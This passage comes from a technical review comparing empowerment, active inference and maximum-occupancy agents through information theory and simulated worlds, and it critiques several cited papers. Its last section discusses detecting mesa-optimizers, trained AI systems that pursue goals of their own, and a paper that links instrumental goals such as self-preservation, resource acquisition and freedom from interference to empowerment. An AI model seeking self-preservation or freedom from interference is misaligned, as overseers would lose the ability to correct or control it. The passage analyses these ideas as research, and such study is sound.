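The published article adds a caveat, missing from the preprint, that an agent that commits to a specific goal stops keeping its options open, so preferences can make active inference behave quite differently from empowerment. In the switch room, for example, when the preferred probability of lamp 1 is 0.7, minimizing F leads the agent to press the first button seven times in eight, and its presses transmit 0.54 bits. If the preferred probability is 0.97, with 0.01 for each other lamp, they transmit 0.08 bits.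 The agent's empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the second button still works even though the agent rarely presses it.

### The exact link

The split of average risk into spread and distance also leads to a result that does connect empowerment with risk. For any channel with finitely many outcomes,

capacity = min over R of max over a of D(p(outcome|a)‖R)

Here R is a reference distribution over outcomes. The R with the smallest worst-case divergence is the center described in the first section, and that divergence is the radius. The original theorem applies directly to standard empowerment, and Ji and colleagues extended it to agents that react along the way. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the original theorem to Gallager and Ryabko, and its interpretation as a radius to Csiszár, who extended the result to a family of divergences.

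The name "redundancy-capacity theorem" comes from data compression. Suppose someone wants to record the lamps in as few bits as possible but must choose a code before learning which button the agent will hold down. A code designed for the distribution R wastes D(p‖R) bits per lamp if the true distribution is p. In the noisy switch room, a code that treats lamps 1 and 2 as equally likely uses 1 bit per lamp. Someone who knew the button would need only 0.469 bits on average, so the code wastes 0.531 bits, whichever button it is. Every other code wastes more for at least one of the buttons. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) states the same equality for a learner that has to predict data from an unknown process, which takes the place of the agent's action.

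The first half of the proof shows that no reference has a worst case below the capacity. For any reference R and any mixture of actions, the average divergence from R is the mutual information plus the divergence of the average outcome from R, so it is at least the mutual information. The largest divergence is at least the average, and this holds for every mixture, including the best one, whose mutual information is the capacity. The second half shows that some reference reaches this value. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) state in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that under the best mixture, every action the agent uses lies equally far from the average outcome, and no unused action lies farther away. If one did, the agent could transmit more by sometimes using it. With this average outcome as the reference, the worst case is therefore exactly the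 capacity.

Pressing the buttons equally often may not produce the center. Suppose one button always lights lamp 1 and another lights lamp 1 or lamp 2 with equal probability. If both are pressed equally often, lamp 1 lights three times in four. The reliable button's outcome distribution is then 0.42 bits from the average, and the other button's is 0.21 bits from it. The best mixture uses the reliable button three times in five, so lamp 1 lights four times in five. Both buttons' distributions are then 0.32 bits from the average, which is the empowerment.

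For an active inference agent with preferences over observations, the reference R can be the preferred distribution, and the divergence from it is then the risk. The theorem implies that, whatever the agent prefers, at least one of its policies has a risk no smaller than its empowerment. An agent with 5 bits of empowerment, for example, has a policy with a risk of at least 5 bits. But an agent that minimizes expected free energy looks for the policy with the smallest risk, and the theorem sets no lower limit on the smallest risk.

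The theorem also shows that equal risk requires no special assumptions when the preferred distribution is the center itself. Every policy in the best mixture then has the same risk, which equals the empowerment. In this case, the two terms in the formula of Friston and colleagues are equal, and the free energy is zero.

Eysenbach and colleagues use the theorem to show what a robot can gain by learning skills before it has a task. The robot learns a set of policies that maximize the information between the choice of skill and the states it visits. An adversary then picks a reward. The robot's penalty combines the reward it fails to collect with how far it has to shift its distribution over states from the starting one. The starting distribution with the smallest worst-case penalty is the average of the learned skills' state distributions, and this penalty equals the maximized information.

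In the noisy switch room, a robot that starts by pressing the buttons equally often has a loss of at most 0.531 bits. If it starts by pressing the first button nine times in ten, an adversary that strongly rewards lamp 2 can raise the loss to almost 1.79 bits.

Eysenbach and colleagues' guarantee assumes an unusually capable learner, a robot that can adjust its distribution over states directly, without collecting data or working out which controller parameters to change. The learned skills also don't include the best policy for every task. Except in special cases, the method learns at most as many skills as there are states, while the number of policies that are optimal for some reward can grow exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and four actions, those limits are ten skills and about a million policies. In one of their examples, which has three states, the method learns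 only two skills because adding a third would lower the information.

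## How do agents behave when these objectives are run side by side?

In published comparisons, agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle wander widely, while agents driven by empowerment or expected free energy settle into a few places and habits. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers set up the agents. The three studies that compare all three objectives come from the Barcelona group that proposed maximum occupancy.

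### Two worlds without hidden information

In *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023) used a grid world and a cart with a pole, and the agents could see the complete state of both. A year later, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reported a more detailed comparison in the same two settings.

The grid world has the same four rooms and food sources as the noisy-room experiment described earlier, but no noise. Each room is five by five cells. Every step uses a unit of energy, and an agent that runs out dies. The empowerment agent looks five steps ahead and always moves to the neighboring state with the highest empowerment. It alternates between the middle of a room, from which it can reach many cells, and the food, where it goes when its energy runs low. The free-energy agent looks 200 steps ahead. *Empowerment, Free Energy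 Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle (MOP) Compared* (Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz), a poster on the same work, reports that even a tiny preference for food makes this agent's behavior deterministic. It ends up occupying a single food source. The maximum occupancy agent enters all four rooms in the long run.

An agent controlling a cart with a pole on it dies if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The empowerment agent considers 125 sequences of pushes over 0.6 seconds and keeps the pole nearly upright. The free-energy agent prefers all states in which it is alive equally, and it also keeps the angle small. The maximum occupancy agent constantly swings the pole from side to side, which the paper compares to dancing.

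### What the settings decide

Because these agents observe their whole environment, ambiguity is zero and the free-energy agent has only risk to minimize. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that if the environment is also deterministic and the agent prefers all living states equally, its objective is the same as collecting a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. The experiments therefore compare maximum occupancy with a drive to survive, and provide little evidence about how an agent that seeks information would behave.

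The lack of variety also comes partly from how the agents are designed to choose actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that their free-energy agent's best policy is deterministic, except when actions tie. Their empowerment agent always takes the highest-scoring action, and on the cart its only variation came from errors in estimating empowerment. Neither theory requires this, and both kinds of agent can instead choose at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, as in the earlier test-room comparison.

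The generalized free energy of the previous section rewards variety because it subtracts the entropy of the agent's choice of policy. In a deterministic, fully visible world where the agent prefers all living states equally, every policy that keeps it alive has the same risk. An agent that minimizes this free energy therefore varies its actions as much as possible while staying alive. Maximizing occupancy leads to the same behavior there, apart from the effect of discounting. The contrast therefore depends on which version of active inference the researchers chose.

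Random choice alone doesn't explain the wandering, though. In the grid world, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran an agent that earned a reward for staying alive and a far smaller one for reaching food, which is almost the same goal as the free-energy agent's. They had it act at random 45 percent of the time so that it lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent. It still spent most of its time near one food source. This agent acts at random however close it is to starving, so it can't stray far without risking starvation. The maximum occupancy agent saves its random moves for when it has energy to spare.

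### Food that an agent has to visit to see

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* adds hidden information. The agent lives in a single room of five by five cells, with food sources in opposite corners, eight steps apart. At each step, a full source has a 20 percent chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20 percent chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source is full only while standing on it. It can store up to 30 units of energy, gains 15 from a meal, and uses 1 per step.

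The maximum occupancy agent travels back and forth between the two food sources. The active inference agent settles at one of them if it always takes the best action. The empowerment agent also settles at one and explores only the area nearby. Food probably attracts the empowerment agent for the same reason as the pushable box in the first section, since two routes to the same cell can leave the agent with different amounts of energy.

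The empowerment result is the weakest of the three. The empowerment agent looks only five steps ahead because a longer horizon would take too much computation, while the other two plan about 100 steps ahead. From one source it can't foresee reaching the other, so the experiment doesn't show what empowerment would favor over a longer horizon. The paper also calls the empowerment policy deterministic by definition, which confuses the empowerment score with the rule for choosing actions based on it.

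(The paper reports a second test, in which a visit can deplete the food. But in its list of settings, a full source stays full with probability 0.8 whether or not the agent is there. Unless that list contains a misprint, the second test repeats the first.)

The maximum occupancy agent varies its actions when its energy is above about 15 and heads for food when it is below that level. This threshold is consistent with the risk of starving. An agent is never more than four steps from the nearest food source. If it starts at that distance, walks straight to the source and waits there, it starves 1 percent of the time when it sets out with 20 units of energy, 4 percent with 15 and 13 percent with 10, assuming the source is equally likely to be full or empty when it arrives.

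An active inference agent that chooses its actions with some randomness also shifts from exploring to seeking food, and its behavior is more varied when it is well fed. This shift is therefore not unique to maximum occupancy.

### Survival against exploration

In the paper, the inverse temperature d controls how randomly the active inference agent acts. The higher d is, the more reliably the agent takes the action with the lowest expected free energy. Its average survival rose from 539 steps at d = 0.5 to 4,883 at d = 10, while the entropy of its position fell from 3.9 bits to 1.0. Visiting all 25 cells equally often would give 4.6 bits. At d = 10, the agent spent 99.8 percent of its time on one food source.

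At d = 0.8, the two agents live about equally long and vary their actions by similar amounts, but they move differently.

| Measure | Maximum occupancy | Active inference at d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

No value of d made the active inference agent travel as often as the maximum occupancy agent. This answers the objection about deterministic choice, at least for active inference, but leaves other objections open.

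One is that food and information are in the same places. A step that ends on a source has 1 bit less ambiguity than a step that ends elsewhere. Risk is also lower there, because the agent prefers all living states equally and its next energy level is uncertain. If it already knows whether the source is full, this uncertainty lowers risk by 0.72 bits. The active inference agent then gets a bonus of 1.72 bits per step for standing on a source, even when it is fully fed. Most of that bonus is for information it can hardly use on a trip. By the time it has walked the eight steps to the other source and back, a source it left full is about as likely to be empty as full. The same agent might travel in an environment with clear views far from the food.

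The maximum occupancy agent gets no such bonus, because the paper sets its weight on state entropy to zero for simplicity. That was harmless in the two deterministic worlds, but it matters here because the food is random. A weight of 1 would give this agent the same 0.72 bits per step for standing on a source, so it would probably stay closer to food as well. With a weight of zero and five actions available in every cell, its objective amounts to acting as randomly as possible without starving.

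The survival figures also depend on the researchers' choice of penalty for death. The active inference agent's stated preferences imply a penalty of about 1,382, but the experiments use 100. At 1,382 the agent lives much longer and explores much less. At zero it often prefers to starve, probably because each step away from food adds ambiguity to its score until it dies. The researchers say they chose 100 because the agent then both survives and explores, but this means it explores more than its own preferences would lead it to.

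These objections leave a fairly narrow conclusion. Maximum occupancy agents wander without preferring particular places, and adding randomness to a survival-seeking or active inference agent did not reproduce this wandering in these worlds. The experiments don't show that active inference agents generally explore little, and they are even weaker evidence about empowerment.

### Other tests of exploration

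Such agents can also be judged by their performance. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards, including empowerment, maximum occupancy and information gain, in computer-generated environments. Expected free energy was not among the six, although information gain is one of its parts. According to Zhou (2024), in *Merits of curiosity*, a slide presentation on the study, how well each reward performed depended heavily on the structure of the environment, and only agents that combined novelty with information gain always came close to the best possible performance. Results from a room with two food sources may therefore not hold in other environments.

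Researchers also disagree about whether empowerment makes an agent explore. Salge and colleagues thought it was not designed to. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) compared a reward inspired by empowerment with one inspired by information gain and found some promising evidence that the empowerment-inspired reward also encourages exploration. The paper did not settle whether one reward can replace the other.

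*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) combines empowerment and information gain into one reward, by adding or multiplying them. An agent needs a model of its world to calculate empowerment, and seeking information improves that model. In the simulations, agents driven by empowerment alone stayed in the corner where they started. Agents driven by the combined reward explored more than those agents did, and more safely than agents driven by information gain alone.

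### A maze in which information raises empowerment

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a small T-shaped maze to illustrate how seeking information can increase empowerment. They propose empowerment as a measure of agency in AI systems and calculate it for an active inference agent in the maze.

One arm of the maze contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue, which shows an arrow pointing to the cheese. Each arm is a trap. Once the agent enters, every later action produces the same observation. The agent observes only cheese, a shock or the direction of the arrow.

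| Situation | What the agent can bring about | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | An arm with an unknown outcome, or the cue | 1 bit |
| In an arm | The same observation again | 0 bits |
| After the cue | Cheese, a shock or the arrow | 1.585 bits |

At the start, left and right lead to the same mixture of cheese and shock, so they count as one option. The arrow separates them, giving the agent three distinct outcomes, or log₂ 3 bits of empowerment. The arrow therefore provides 1 bit of information but raises empowerment by only 0.585 bits. The gap in empowerment between the cue and the arms is larger, partly because the arms are traps. Even if the arrow pointed in a random direction, the agent would still have 1 bit of empowerment after visiting the cue because it would not be trapped.

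The cue doesn't change what the actions do, but it raises the empowerment calculated from the agent's beliefs, which Wilson and colleagues call subjective empowerment. For someone who knows where the cheese is, the maze offers 1.585 bits of empowerment from the start.

This rise follows from a general property of channels. The capacity of an average of several channels is never greater than the average of their capacities, so information that takes no time or resources to get and doesn't alter the situation can't lower subjective empowerment on average. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in the switch room or the dead room of the first section. Its subjective empowerment is 0.32 bits. Learning which room it is in changes this to 1 bit for the switch room or 0 bits for the dead room, so a particular piece of news can lower empowerment even though the average rises to 0.5 bits.

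Wilson and colleagues conclude that an agent that minimizes free energy doesn't need empowerment as a separate objective. One reason to doubt this is that the two objectives lead to different behavior in the maze. After seeing the arrow, the active inference agent goes to the cheese, even though that location is a trap with zero empowerment. An agent that maximized empowerment would stay at the cue and never eat. Information also contributes to empowerment only if it concerns the effects of the agent's own actions, which the information from the lamps in the random room does not.

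The agent isn't guaranteed to visit the cue first either. It plans only one step ahead, so its only reason to visit the cue is the information. Suppose it gives cheese a preferred probability of 0.7 and each of the other three observations 0.1. Expected free energy, which the agent minimises, is then 1.92 bits for either arm and 2.32 bits for the cue, so the agent walks into the trap. If it keeps cheese at 0.7 but gives the shock 0.01 and each arrow direction 0.145, expected free energy is 3.58 bits for either arm and 1.79 bits for the cue, so it visits the cue first.

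Wilson and colleagues also point out that the effect disappears in the standard version of the maze from pymdp, a software library for active inference, where the agent also senses its position. Left and right then already lead to different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start. They suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. That would restore the rise from 1 to 1.585 bits in this maze, but the measure would then depend on the agent's preferences as well as on what it can do.

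One proposal for governing AI sorts systems by their empowerment. Systems with zero empowerment would respond only to physical constraints, while those with high empowerment would need social norms or changes to their preferences. The maze doesn't support this sorting, because the same agent can go from intermediate to high to zero agency in two moves. Empowerment here describes the agent's situation, so a capable system in a locked room would score low.

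### Empowerment in a formula for agency

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, is concerned with mesa-optimizers, parts of a trained AI system that pursue goals of their own. To detect them, Kapelko wants to measure how close a system's objective is to that of an ideal agent. That ideal agent minimizes

A = α × curiosity + β × empowerment + γ × mesa

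The curiosity term is the agent's prediction error, the empowerment term is the usual channel capacity, and the last term covers goals unrelated to either.

Kapelko presents this as a loss that follows from active inference, but it contains neither risk nor ambiguity. The empowerment term also has the wrong sign if the weights are positive, since an agent that minimizes the sum would try to minimize its empowerment. We can see the effect in the test rooms for an agent that knows how they work, with α = β = 1 and no mesa term.

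| Room | Prediction error | Empowerment | Sum, as printed | Difference, with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| Noisy switch | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits | 1 bit | −0.062 bits |
| Random | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The agent chooses the dead room under the printed formula. If the sign is reversed, it chooses the switch room, which is clearly closer to what Kapelko intends. The curiosity term has a similar problem: the text describes an agent that seeks out prediction errors, but the formula penalizes them.

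Kapelko then assigns instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final goal, to the terms of the formula. The paper lists resource acquisition and freedom from interference under empowerment, and self-preservation under both curiosity and empowerment. It labels three others, including self-improvement, "curiosity or empowerment only". The abstract calls this empirical evidence, but the paper contains no experiment and derives none of these assignments.

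Some of the goals Kapelko lists are plausible, since a dead agent has no empowerment and resources often widen the range of things an agent can bring about. The benefit of resources depends on the horizon, though, and the five-step agent in the room with two food sources gains nothing from food eight steps away. Kapelko's list also includes preventing counterfeit utility, where an agent merely fakes success at its goals. This looks doubtful, because empowerment counts effects on the agent's own sensor, and an agent could raise it by wiring its buttons directly to that sensor. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on weak formal grounds and that the list of goals may be incomplete.

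The paper claims to have shown that the formula is smooth and convex, but it discusses only smoothness. Empowerment is also not always infinitely smooth. For the puck on flat ice, the curvature of empowerment as a function of energy suddenly halves at an energy of 2.24, where the second push pattern starts to receive a share of the energy.

Kapelko infers from these properties that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously when large models are trained. The calculation gives an error of 10⁻³⁶⁰ for a network with 20 layers and 10 billion parameters, but it treats a lower limit on the network size needed for a given accuracy as the exact size. At best, the result shows how closely such a network could imitate the ideal agent, not whether training would make it do so.
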